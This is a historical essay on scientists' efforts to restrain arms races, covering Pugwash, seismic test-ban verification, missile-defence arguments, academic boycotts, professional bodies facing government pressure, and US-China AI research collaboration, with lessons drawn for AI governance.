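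In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. By December Khrushchev had offered Kennedy three of them on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. Few of the scientists' proposals in this history reached a head of government so visibly. But the Americans did not think the boxes could replace inspections, and they wanted at least seven inspections a year. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that about three would be enough. The negotiator denied it, and Khrushchev felt cheated. Informal talks can cause such misunderstandings because nobody keeps an agreed record.

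The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. The three governments gave up testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust".

The treaty counts as restraint, since three states stopped a kind of nuclear testing they had done hundreds of times. But the limit was narrow, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The scientists had helped establish which tests a government could detect from abroad, and the treaty's terms closely followed that distinction. They had less to do with its timing, since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger about fallout had given both leaders reasons to sign an agreement.

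### The argument against missile defences

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing systems to shoot down incoming missiles. Some American strategists and scientists thought these defences would make nuclear war more likely, though most people assumed they were harmless. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them can shoot down 100. If its rival fires all its missiles first, the defence stops only a tenth of them. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can stop the remaining 100. The defence is most useful if the country that has it strikes first, so its rival has reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

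*The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces how this idea spread. An American epistemic community developed it, and the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. The idea also reached Soviet experts through Pugwash and other contacts, and it eventually became the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

Soviet listeners took years to accept the argument against missile defences. American physicists presented it at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, and their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. A month later Andrei Sakharov privately urged the party leadership to accept a joint halt to missile defences.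 Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*. The private talks that Szilard had suggested also continued, and the physicist who led the Soviet side, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was well connected in the party.

In June 1968 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate with the United States on limiting missile defenses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each country could check the other's compliance by satellite, because a missile defense system needed enormous radars that took years to build.

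The argument persisted in Moscow. After Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Soviet scientists under Roald Sagdeev advised their government not to copy it and to rely on cheaper countermeasures, as Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

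The question that the 1963 treaty had avoided came back in August 1985, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could reliably verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's aims as showing that verification was no obstacle to a ban and improving estimates of the size of explosions.

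By mid-July 1986, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called this the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. Soviet seismologists helped run the stations.

The party leadership formally approved the project only on 9 July, when the Americans were already in Kazakhstan. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) accepted a memo from six senior men, including the foreign and defence ministers. It put the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, in charge and instructed the propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. Party leaders plainly saw a chance to embarrass Washington, but they also let American scientists put instruments beside one of the most secret places in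 the country.

At first the Americans had no Soviet tests to record, and when testing resumed in February 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. They could still study how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock, and that September the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to measure how sensitive the stations were.

This mattered because American officials had been accusing Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that both countries had observed since the 1970s. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, which rises by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. The hotter rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion would register about 0.4 higher at Semipalatinsk. Using the Nevada scale there would overestimate the yield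 about threefold (10^(0.4/0.8) ≈ 3.2) and could make a permitted 150-kiloton test look like one of more than 450. For years, American analysts corrected for only part of this difference.

Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, write that the project showed the accusations to be mistaken and got stalled negotiations moving. The first claim is stronger than the second, although other seismologists had been questioning the accusations for years. Three stations in Kazakhstan also could not monitor a country the size of the Soviet Union. On 1 August 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium, a tremor occurred near another Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Smith, in *Geosciences*, explains that data from the region were not enough to identify the tremor, and that only readings from distant stations showed it had been an earthquake.

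The two governments reacted differently. The Soviet leadership had long treated inspection as a cover for spying, and it now had an example of foreign monitoring that had done no harm. In December 1987 it signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that allowed extensive inspections on its territory, though Gorbachev had many other reasons to do so. The Reagan administration went on testing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. Paine worked for NRDC and was not neutral, but the administration also said openly that it needed tests to maintain and develop its weapons, a need that better monitoring could not remove. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 both ratified the 150-kiloton limit with new verification rules. The United States stopped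 testing in 1992, after Congress voted to require a pause.

### Were these scientists independent?

Pugwash's youth organisation credits the early conferences with formative work on five treaties (ISYP's *What is Pugwash?*). Sceptics doubt that Pugwash was independent or important enough to deserve this credit.

Soviet evidence weakens the case that Pugwash scientists acted independently of their governments. The Communist Party chose the Soviet delegates, wrote their instructions and used the conferences as propaganda. When Topchiev read out a greeting from Khrushchev at the 1958 conference in Austria, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet group simply repeated its government's position.

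The Americans had more freedom, but officials put pressure on them too. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee portrayed them as dupes of Soviet propaganda. The historian Paul Rubinson shows that Lyndon Johnson's administration later withdrew much of its support. When a 1964 conference criticised American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, a senior State Department official told the physicist Bernard Feld, who chaired the American group, that the whole exercise might be useless. At the next conference Feld took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he thought Washington was testing him. The State Department sent no official delegate, so that it could disown the results, but it discreetly briefed the Americans who went.

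The treaties can also be explained without the scientists. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because it served people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. By 1972 the Soviet defences around Moscow were performing badly, and the US Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American system, so neither government was giving up much that it could count on having. On this view, leaders sign treaties when they want to, and scientists give them a justification.

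*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on interviews and documents from Soviet archives. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred to work through openly pro-communist peace groups. Khrushchev overruled the ministry after Szilard convinced him that Pugwash and the private talks were worthwhile. The 1986 resolution was similar in that it endorsed an agreement scientists had already made. In both cases, a leader took up something that his officials had not proposed.

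The archival evidence is also biased. Soviet scientists who wanted permission to travel had good reason to exaggerate their influence abroad in their reports, and Western scientists liked to think that the Soviet government was listening to them. Evangelista told an interviewer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). He also rejects describing Pugwash as an epistemic community, because its members disagreed about inspections and missile defences, and governments seldom treated its advice as authoritative.

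The sceptics are probably right that scientists seldom made a leader want an agreement. They are less convincing when they object that Soviet scientists were not independent. A delegate who only repeated the party line still heard the American argument and reported it to people whom no American scientist could reach. Lüscher's account suggests that Soviet scientists kept that access because they seemed loyal. The party would have sent someone else if they had spoken as freely as their Western colleagues wished.

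### Boycotting for colleagues in prison

Some Soviet scientists did speak freely. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, led an unofficial committee that monitored whether the Soviet Union honoured the human rights terms of the 1975 Helsinki agreement. After his arrest in February 1977, 220 European and American physicists telegraphed their concern to the Soviet Academy (The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Protest Dissident’s Arrest*). A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. In July 1978 another court sentenced Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and campaigner for Jewish emigration, to thirteen years. Twenty-six Nobel laureates warned the Academy that his trial would make Western scientists less willing to join exchanges (JTA's *Nobel Winners, Including Lenin Prize Winner. Urge Shcharansky’s Release* (1978)).

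More than 2,400 American scientists then signed pledges to limit cooperation with the Soviet Union. Most promised to withhold all personal cooperation until both men were free. Others would continue only existing exchanges and not attend conferences in the country. According to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*, the signers included 40% of the physics and mathematics departments at Berkeley and a quarter of the California Institute of Technology's faculty.

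The boycott's signers were counting on Soviet science needing the West. Orlov had made a similar point in 1973, when he wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the country's intellectual backwardness was partly due to its scientists' isolation, according to the National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020). The signers lost trips and joint projects, far less than the dissidents were losing. APS's *Human Rights*, an account by the campaign's organisers, describes a smuggled letter in which Sakharov and the mathematician Naum Meiman praised the boycott on behalf of many dissidents.

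In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) started its own pledge, and the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings. *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the record of a Helsinki Commission hearing, includes a bill that a congressman introduced to limit official exchanges. Other scientists wanted to keep the exchanges going, because a boycott also cut off Soviet colleagues who had done nothing wrong, along with the contacts that arms control advice depended on.

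All three men were free by the end of 1986. Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange in February, Orlov left in October as part of a deal over an American journalist, and Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow in December. The boycott had by then lasted seven years without winning anyone's release, and the releases came when a new leader wanted better relations with the West. The boycott probably helped keep Western governments asking for the three men's release, but it would be hard to claim more than that.

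Sakharov's return soon mattered for arms control. In February 1987 he argued at a public forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on Reagan giving up his missile defence plans. Stone had made a related argument in Moscow in April 1985, that once reductions were under way there would be "no political support for Star Wars", according to a presentation from ICTP. Two weeks after the forum, Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, which cleared the way for that year's treaty. Sakharov was not the only influence on this decision, since several of Gorbachev's advisers wanted the same thing.

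### What the successes had in common

Scientists helped bring about arms limits when they could reach leaders, when they could settle part of the dispute by measurement, when leaders had political reasons to want an agreement, and when each side could check on the other. They usually failed if any one of these conditions was missing. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi had access to the government and a plausible way to detect hydrogen bomb tests, but Truman did not want a pledge to forgo the bomb. In 1962 both leaders wanted a test ban, but nobody could verify a ban on underground tests to American satisfaction. By 1986 seismologists could verify most of an underground ban, but Reagan did not want one.

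AI researchers have some access to officials in both countries, and the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to hold may be an opportunity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an attempt to use that access, and Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents them as an heir to Pugwash. The technical conditions look harder to meet. Seismologists could test their methods by setting off an explosion of known size, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on the chance of losing control of a future AI system. Satellites can find a large data centre, as they could a missile defence radar, but they cannot show what its computers are training. The closest equivalent to the Semipalatinsk project would be for American and Chinese researchers to try out monitoring equipment in each other's data centres before their governments agree on any limit.

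## Professional bodies when their governments are in conflict

Scientists attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals and had no way to penalise a colleague. Professional societies, journals and conferences can penalise researchers because they decide who may join, review, publish or attend. If researchers in rival countries want access to the same journals and conferences, the threat of exclusion could in principle enforce a safety rule on both sides. But governments in conflict have often wanted professional bodies to use that power for the state instead.

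### The manifesto of 1914 and the boycott

On 4 October 1914, two months into the First World War, 93 German scientists, artists and scholars published an appeal to the "civilized world". *The Manifesto of the 93* (1914) denied that Germany had caused the war, wronged Belgium or treated the city of Louvain brutally. German troops had burned Louvain's university library and killed more than 200 civilians there. The signers included Max Planck, Fritz Haber, Wilhelm Röntgen and many others who had worked with foreign colleagues for decades. Some later admitted that they had signed without reading the text.

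The physician Georg Nicolai wrote a reply to the manifesto of the 93 with Albert Einstein and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, who had also signed the original. Their *Manifesto to the Europeans* (1914) predicted that the war would probably leave "only the vanquished" and asked educated people of all nations to press for peace terms that would not cause new wars. Nicolai circulated it among many professors. According to the editors of the Einstein Papers, only one more person signed, a philosophy graduate named Otto Buek, and the four never released the text on its own. The count of 93 to 4 exaggerates the difference in opinion, since signing the first manifesto carried no risk in Germany and signing the second could damage a career. The army later demoted Nicolai over his anti-war views.

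On 21 October, British scholars answered with the *Reply to the German Professors*. It expressed respect and even "personal friendship" for some of the signers, but called the accusations against Britain baseless. It ended by supporting what it, too, called "a war of defense" (text reproduced by the University of Stuttgart). The Kulturbund, a league of German scholars and artists, replied that even eminent and truth-loving people on opposing sides could no longer understand each other. Friendship made these letters more polite, but each group still backed its own government.

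A few people protected professional ties. The French Academy of Sciences expelled German members who had signed the manifesto, but Planck helped persuade the Prussian Academy to postpone any decision about its members from enemy countries until after the war. When the physicist Wilhelm Wien proposed that German journals suppress citations to English papers, his colleague Friedrich Paschen refused.

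After the war, the Allied academies meant to make the exclusion of scientists from enemy countries permanent. Between October 1918 and July 1919, as the historian Robert Fox recounts, delegates from twelve Allied nations founded the International Research Council to run world science through a union for each discipline. They excluded Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire, and planned no review of the statutes until 1931. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* traces the justification to the 1914 manifesto. But the ban applied to whole countries, so it also covered people who had refused to sign the manifesto, such as the mathematician David Hilbert.

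Opposition to the ban came from academies in neutral countries and increasingly from the Allied side. Australia's research council voted unanimously in 1922 for ending it, according to the Press Association. *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture* describes how the American delegation appealed for an end to the ban at the mathematicians' congress of 1924, with support from the British, Italians, Dutch and Scandinavians. French and Belgian delegates resisted longest. The physicists' union agreed informally to stay mostly dormant until it could admit Germans, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*.

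The International Research Council dropped its ban on Germany and the other former Central Powers in 1926, the year Germany joined the League of Nations. The German academies then declined the invitation to join, and a new council replaced the old one in 1931.

Professional bodies can therefore enforce a rule across borders for years. But this rule matched what the winning governments wanted, and it ended when those governments reconciled with Germany. Economists have since found that the split reduced scientific output.

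### The German Physical Society under Hitler

In April 1933 the new German government ordered the dismissal of most Jewish civil servants, including university physicists. The German Physical Society did not protest publicly. Its members did resist that September, when Johannes Stark, a Nobel laureate and early supporter of Hitler, tried to take over its leadership. The outgoing chairman, Max von Laue, opened the meeting with a speech comparing attacks on relativity to the Church's treatment of Galileo, and the members chose Karl Mey, an industrial physicist, over Stark. Stark and Philipp Lenard, one of the signers of 1914, led a movement for "German physics", which rejected relativity as Jewish.

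Jewish physicists could stay in the society for another five years, though most left or emigrated. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist in the United States, resigned in 1937 because the society had never protested attacks on its members. On 9 December 1938, a month after the November pogrom, the chairman Peter Debye wrote to members that Jews could no longer belong because of "compelling circumstances", and asked Jewish members to resign.

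The German Physical Society held out longer than many German organisations against excluding Jews, but in December 1938 its chairman, Peter Debye, asked the few Jewish members who remained to resign. The Education Ministry wanted learned societies to exclude Jews, and Nazi physicists inside the society were pressing for it too. Historians still argue about whether Debye, a Dutch citizen who left for the United States in 1940, could have refused.

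The society fought harder for physics. In January 1942 Carl Ramsauer, its chairman from 1940, petitioned the education minister with evidence that Germany was falling behind American physics, and said attacks on modern theory were to blame. Officials had already begun to lose patience with "German physics", and Ramsauer helped end its influence. He also got physicists released from military service by arguing that physics would help win the war. The society preserved relativity, quantum theory and some control over its own affairs by becoming more useful to the government that had driven out its colleagues.

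### Soviet psychiatry and American interrogation

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, had to judge the conduct of its Soviet member. Soviet psychiatrists were confining political dissidents to mental hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a persistent wish to reform society. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky got copies of psychiatric reports to the West, but the WPA declined to act on them at its congress that year. Bukovsky went to prison, as did Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist whose independent assessment had found a dissident general sane.

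British psychiatrists and others kept raising the Soviet abuse of psychiatry. At the 1977 congress in Honolulu, the assembly of the World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse by 90 votes to 88 and agreed to set up a committee to review complaints. The Soviet psychiatric society would not cooperate with the committee. Several national societies wanted the next congress, in July 1983, to suspend or expel the Soviet society, but it resigned early that year.

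The Soviet psychiatric society's withdrawal from the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) did not free the dissidents held in psychiatric hospitals. The practice declined in the late 1980s, as Gorbachev's government released dissidents of all kinds. But Soviet psychiatrists wanted to rejoin, and the WPA readmitted them in 1989 only after they publicly acknowledged the abuse. Exclusion probably gave reformers in Moscow one more reason to act. The societies that voted to condemn the abuse had a relatively easy decision, because Western governments were glad to see the Soviet Union criticised.

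After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists helped the US government interrogate prisoners, and two of them designed the CIA's programme of waterboarding and other brutal methods. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations. Most of the task force's voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

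A year later the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly. The Pentagon then said it would try to use psychologists instead. The psychiatrists' refusal had moved the work to another profession, so the members of one professional society could be replaced by those of another.

In 2008 nearly 60% of voting members of the American Psychological Association (APA) chose to bar psychologists from sites that violated international law, but the leadership did little to enforce the ban. In 2014, after a journalist's book accused the association of complicity, its board hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report found that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethical guidelines no stricter than the department's existing rules. Hoffman concluded that the APA officials mainly wanted to please the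 department, which employed and funded many psychologists, and that they had avoided learning what was happening to prisoners. Several people he criticised rejected his findings and sued for defamation.

In August 2015, the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, and within months the military withdrew them from that role at Guantánamo Bay. This was an observable restraint, but it came about six years after President Barack Obama had closed the CIA's interrogation programme, so the association changed its rule when the government no longer wanted much from it.

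### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. Six days later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York corporation with members in about 160 countries, issued guidance. People from listed companies could still be members, attend open conferences and submit papers, but they could not see anyone else's submission until after acceptance, so they could not act as ordinary reviewers or editors (IEEE, 2019).

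The distinction came from export law, under which sharing technical information can count as an export, even in an email or a conversation. Published papers and open meetings are exempt. A manuscript under review is confidential, and IEEE's lawyers evidently feared that showing it to a Huawei engineer would be illegal. Violators could face large fines or prison.

Chinese scholars objected to the ban at once. On 30 May the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society and advised its members not to submit papers to the society or review for it (Zhao, *China's Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away*, 2019). Meng reported that the CCF would also remove some IEEE journals from its list, which many Chinese universities use to judge academics' work. Several prominent academics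 resigned from IEEE editorial boards and ten Chinese institutions issued a joint protest, according to Synced (2019). David Ha, a researcher at Google, also publicly criticised the ban. IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, reportedly had not known how the decision was made (Sixth Tone, *Chinese Scholars Protest as Trade Tensions Spill Into Academia*, 2019).

IEEE gave way on 2 June, eleven days after its first guidance, and issued a replacement statement that allowed employees of listed companies to edit and review. In *A message from the IEEE President* (2019), José Moura credited talks with the US government, which had clarified how the export rules applied, and thanked members for their feedback. The protest probably made IEEE's leaders more eager to find out how much the law required, though it did not change the law.

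### NeurIPS and the sanctions list, 2026

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose foundation is a California corporation, repeated much of this in March 2026. Its handbook of 23 March linked to a US Treasury tool for searching several sanctions lists, and implied that NeurIPS would reject papers from anyone on them. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that this would have shut out dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Baptista of Reuters noted that earlier rules had covered only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). SDNs are people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business.

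The CCF responded on 25 March by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. In the statement, which *Guangming Daily* (2026) reproduced in part, it said it would remove the conference from its recommended list if NeurIPS did not correct itself. Researchers elsewhere joined the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution or sanctioned country, refused to review that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

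On 27 March the larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count its papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day and apologized, blaming a miscommunication with its legal team and saying it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. The corrected rule bars only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them.

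The mistake may well have been honest, since nobody has produced evidence that the US government asked for the wider ban. But the boycott almost certainly sped up the correction. More of the previous year's conference papers had come from China than from the United States, so the organisers could not easily do without Chinese authors and reviewers.

The Chinese boycott began as a defence of open exchange, but it outlasted the policy it opposed and became a reason for Chinese researchers to stay away from an international conference. In April CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier review rounds told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

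### Law, money and the power to exclude

| Body | Dependence on a state | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International Research Council, 1919–26 | Allied academies founded it | The ban held until governments reconciled |
| German Physical Society, 1938 | Operated under the Nazi government | It pushed out its Jewish members |
| WPA, 1977–83 | No single government controlled it | The Soviet society left before a vote |
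| APA, 2005–15 | The Pentagon employed and funded many psychologists | It accommodated the Pentagon, then banned the work |
| IEEE, 2019 | New York corporation | It limited Huawei staff, then reversed in 11 days |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | California foundation | It barred listed institutions, then reversed in four days |

Sanctions law matters most for the computing bodies, and its restrictions vary more than the two disputes suggested. The Commerce Department's Entity List concerns exports, while the Treasury's SDN list covers services of almost every kind. As IEEE explained to its members, an organisation can be on both. NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, so it cannot publish a paper from an SDN even if every reviewer wants it to. Huawei's engineers can publish because the company is under milder restrictions. If the Treasury named a leading Chinese AI laboratory an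 SDN, NeurIPS would have to exclude it.

The penalties also encourage bodies to restrict more than they must. IEEE and NeurIPS each started with an overly broad rule and narrowed it only after protests. The US government has sometimes backed down too. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

Some researchers want NeurIPS to leave American jurisdiction. RISC-V International, which maintains an open design standard for computer chips, set a precedent in 2020 by moving its legal home from the United States to Switzerland to reassure foreign members. A similar move would help NeurIPS only partly, because US sanctions bind American citizens and companies wherever they are, and the conference depends on many of them as reviewers, authors and sponsors. A conference based in China would have to follow Chinese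 law instead, which would worry foreign researchers at least as much.

Funders can divide researchers even when a conference admits everyone. From fiscal year 2027, the US National Science Foundation intends to bar the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on federal restricted lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). The ban would also cover those organisations' employees and replace case-by-case approval (Quaggin, 2026). CAST's decision put pressure on researchers in China by withholding travel money and professional credit.

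Expulsion is a weaker penalty in computing than in medicine because nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. American psychologists generally need a state licence to treat patients, and a serious ethics finding can put that licence at risk.

### Could they enforce a safety rule?

Professional bodies could probably enforce rules on published research. Conferences already do so on a large scale. In June 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its rules on AI-written text, and would require evidence of substantial human work for another 123. Its 2024 policy on academic integrity also proposed sharing data with related conferences, which could make it harder for someone caught breaking a rule at one conference to carry on at another.

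Suppose NeurIPS rejected any paper presenting a method for AI systems to train their successors unless the paper reported specified safety tests. Academics in both countries would have good reason to comply. Reviewers could check that the tests were reported, but could not easily tell whether a bad result had been left out. The rule would work best if the CCF made it a condition for inclusion on its recommended list, because Chinese researchers could not then avoid it by publishing at home. The CCF has shown that it can threaten a conference's standing within two days.

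A frontier AI company that keeps its methods secret could ignore a professional body's rule and lose only some prestige and perhaps a few recruits, so the rule would bind those who matter least to the race. Professional bodies could bind frontier companies only if those companies made compliance a condition of employment or governments wrote the rule into law.

A stricter rule, such as expelling anyone who works on a banned type of system, might also be illegal in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient toward a rule that slowed rival AI companies, because it would not be a price agreement. But the lawyers of a professional body that adopted such a rule would still have to plan for a lawsuit,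 and IEEE's and NeurIPS's lawyers have been cautious about much smaller risks.

The politics would be harder still, because the bodies that acted firmly were mostly opposing a foreign government or doing what their own government wanted. The CCF and CAST defended Chinese researchers against American rules, which was also Beijing's position. APA members eventually overruled their leaders on work for their own government, but it took ten years. A safety rule that slowed the AI race would need American and Chinese professional societies to act against their own governments' wishes at about the same time, while each government was telling its researchers that the other side would not comply.

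## What publication data and surveys show about AI researchers' ties and views

Publication records show how quickly scientists in rival countries stop working together and reading one another's work. Surveys record what AI researchers say about risk, military work and the pace of development. Both are weak evidence of solidarity, because a joint paper usually helps its authors' careers and answering a survey requires no sacrifice.

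### How fast science split after 1914

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage from the First World War and the boycott of German scientists that followed. They collected papers from 160 leading journals and used two worldwide directories of professors to find where authors were based. For each of about 35,000 papers, they calculated what share of its references to research from the previous five years went to the author's own country, to its allies and to the enemy camp.

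After 1914, the enemy camp's share of references fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which the economists describe as a decline of about 85%. That figure also reflects a rise in references to home research, so it does not mean that 85% of references to enemy research disappeared. By the same measure, references to the enemy's most influential 1% of research fell by 131%. References to research from allied countries fell much less.

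The main cause seems to have been lost access rather than hostility. Before the war, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days after publication to reach Harvard's library. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. References to the enemy's pre-war research, which scientists had already read, did not fall disproportionately. Many scientists apparently kept citing foreign colleagues whose work they knew, even while some of them signed manifestos against those colleagues' countries.

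The split also outlasted the boycott. The relative fall in references was 0.25 during the boycott and still 0.19 from its end to 1930.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on the best research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from research they had relied on also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination, and the losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

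Even if a split slows science, it may not restrain the AI race. The slowdown after 1914 did not stop either side from developing poison gas. A split today would also interfere less with reading than the one after 1914 did, because anyone can download a new Chinese or American paper the day it appears online. It would do more harm to joint projects and private conversations, which researchers need to find out whether the other side would hold back.

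### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors charged several academics, often over undisclosed links to China, and some of the best-known cases failed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran a related investigation. According to the think tank CSIS, the NIH contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists between 2018 and 2020, and at least 54 reportedly lost their jobs.

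Chinese researchers who had written papers with Americans before the Initiative later saw their yearly citations fall by 13% more than those who had written with Europeans. In the United States, a team led by the economist Ruixue Jia found that scientists with a history of working with China became less productive after 2019 and that citations to their work fell by 10%, according to the news site Setopati. Jia's team studied the effects of the NIH investigation, so the result applies to medical research more directly than to AI.

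*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme. Scientists in China also began citing American research less, while Americans cited Chinese research as much as before.

The fullest evidence on scientists leaving the United States comes from a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Researchers at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the responses. About 42% of respondents were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, helped distribute the survey, and people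 who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer.

At least 1,400 ethnic Chinese scientists left US institutions for Chinese ones in 2021, according to Lo (*At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*). The China Initiative was probably not the only reason, since Chinese universities were also offering better jobs and the pandemic had disrupted many people's lives.

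The American government investigated a few hundred people but never banned joint research in general, whereas the Allies had banned German scientists from conferences. Many more people became cautious. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in 2026 that people worried about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at a leading public university said it was now very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. The scientists with the most to fear often had the closest contacts in both countries, and any joint action would depend on them.

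### How often American and Chinese AI researchers write together

According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, researchers in the United States and China wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010 and far more than any other pair of countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites a count of more than 46,000 joint papers over a decade.

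Growth in joint US-Chinese AI papers had already slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the lowest rate since 2010, according to an earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The same paper links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less US-Chinese collaboration. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from another database, told The Wire China that joint AI work peaked in 2019.

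Some of the disagreement about whether ties are growing comes from dividing the same joint papers by different totals. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) uses almost 500,000 papers published between 1990 and 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors rose, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell after 2017. Both can happen at once if China's total output grows faster than America's.

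In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to correct for size. They used almost two million AI papers to estimate how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if international partnerships formed at random, given each country's total number of partnerships. In a simple version of this test, if the US and China both double their international work and other countries do not, the expected number of US-China papers more than doubles, so the actual number can double and still fall relative to the expected number.

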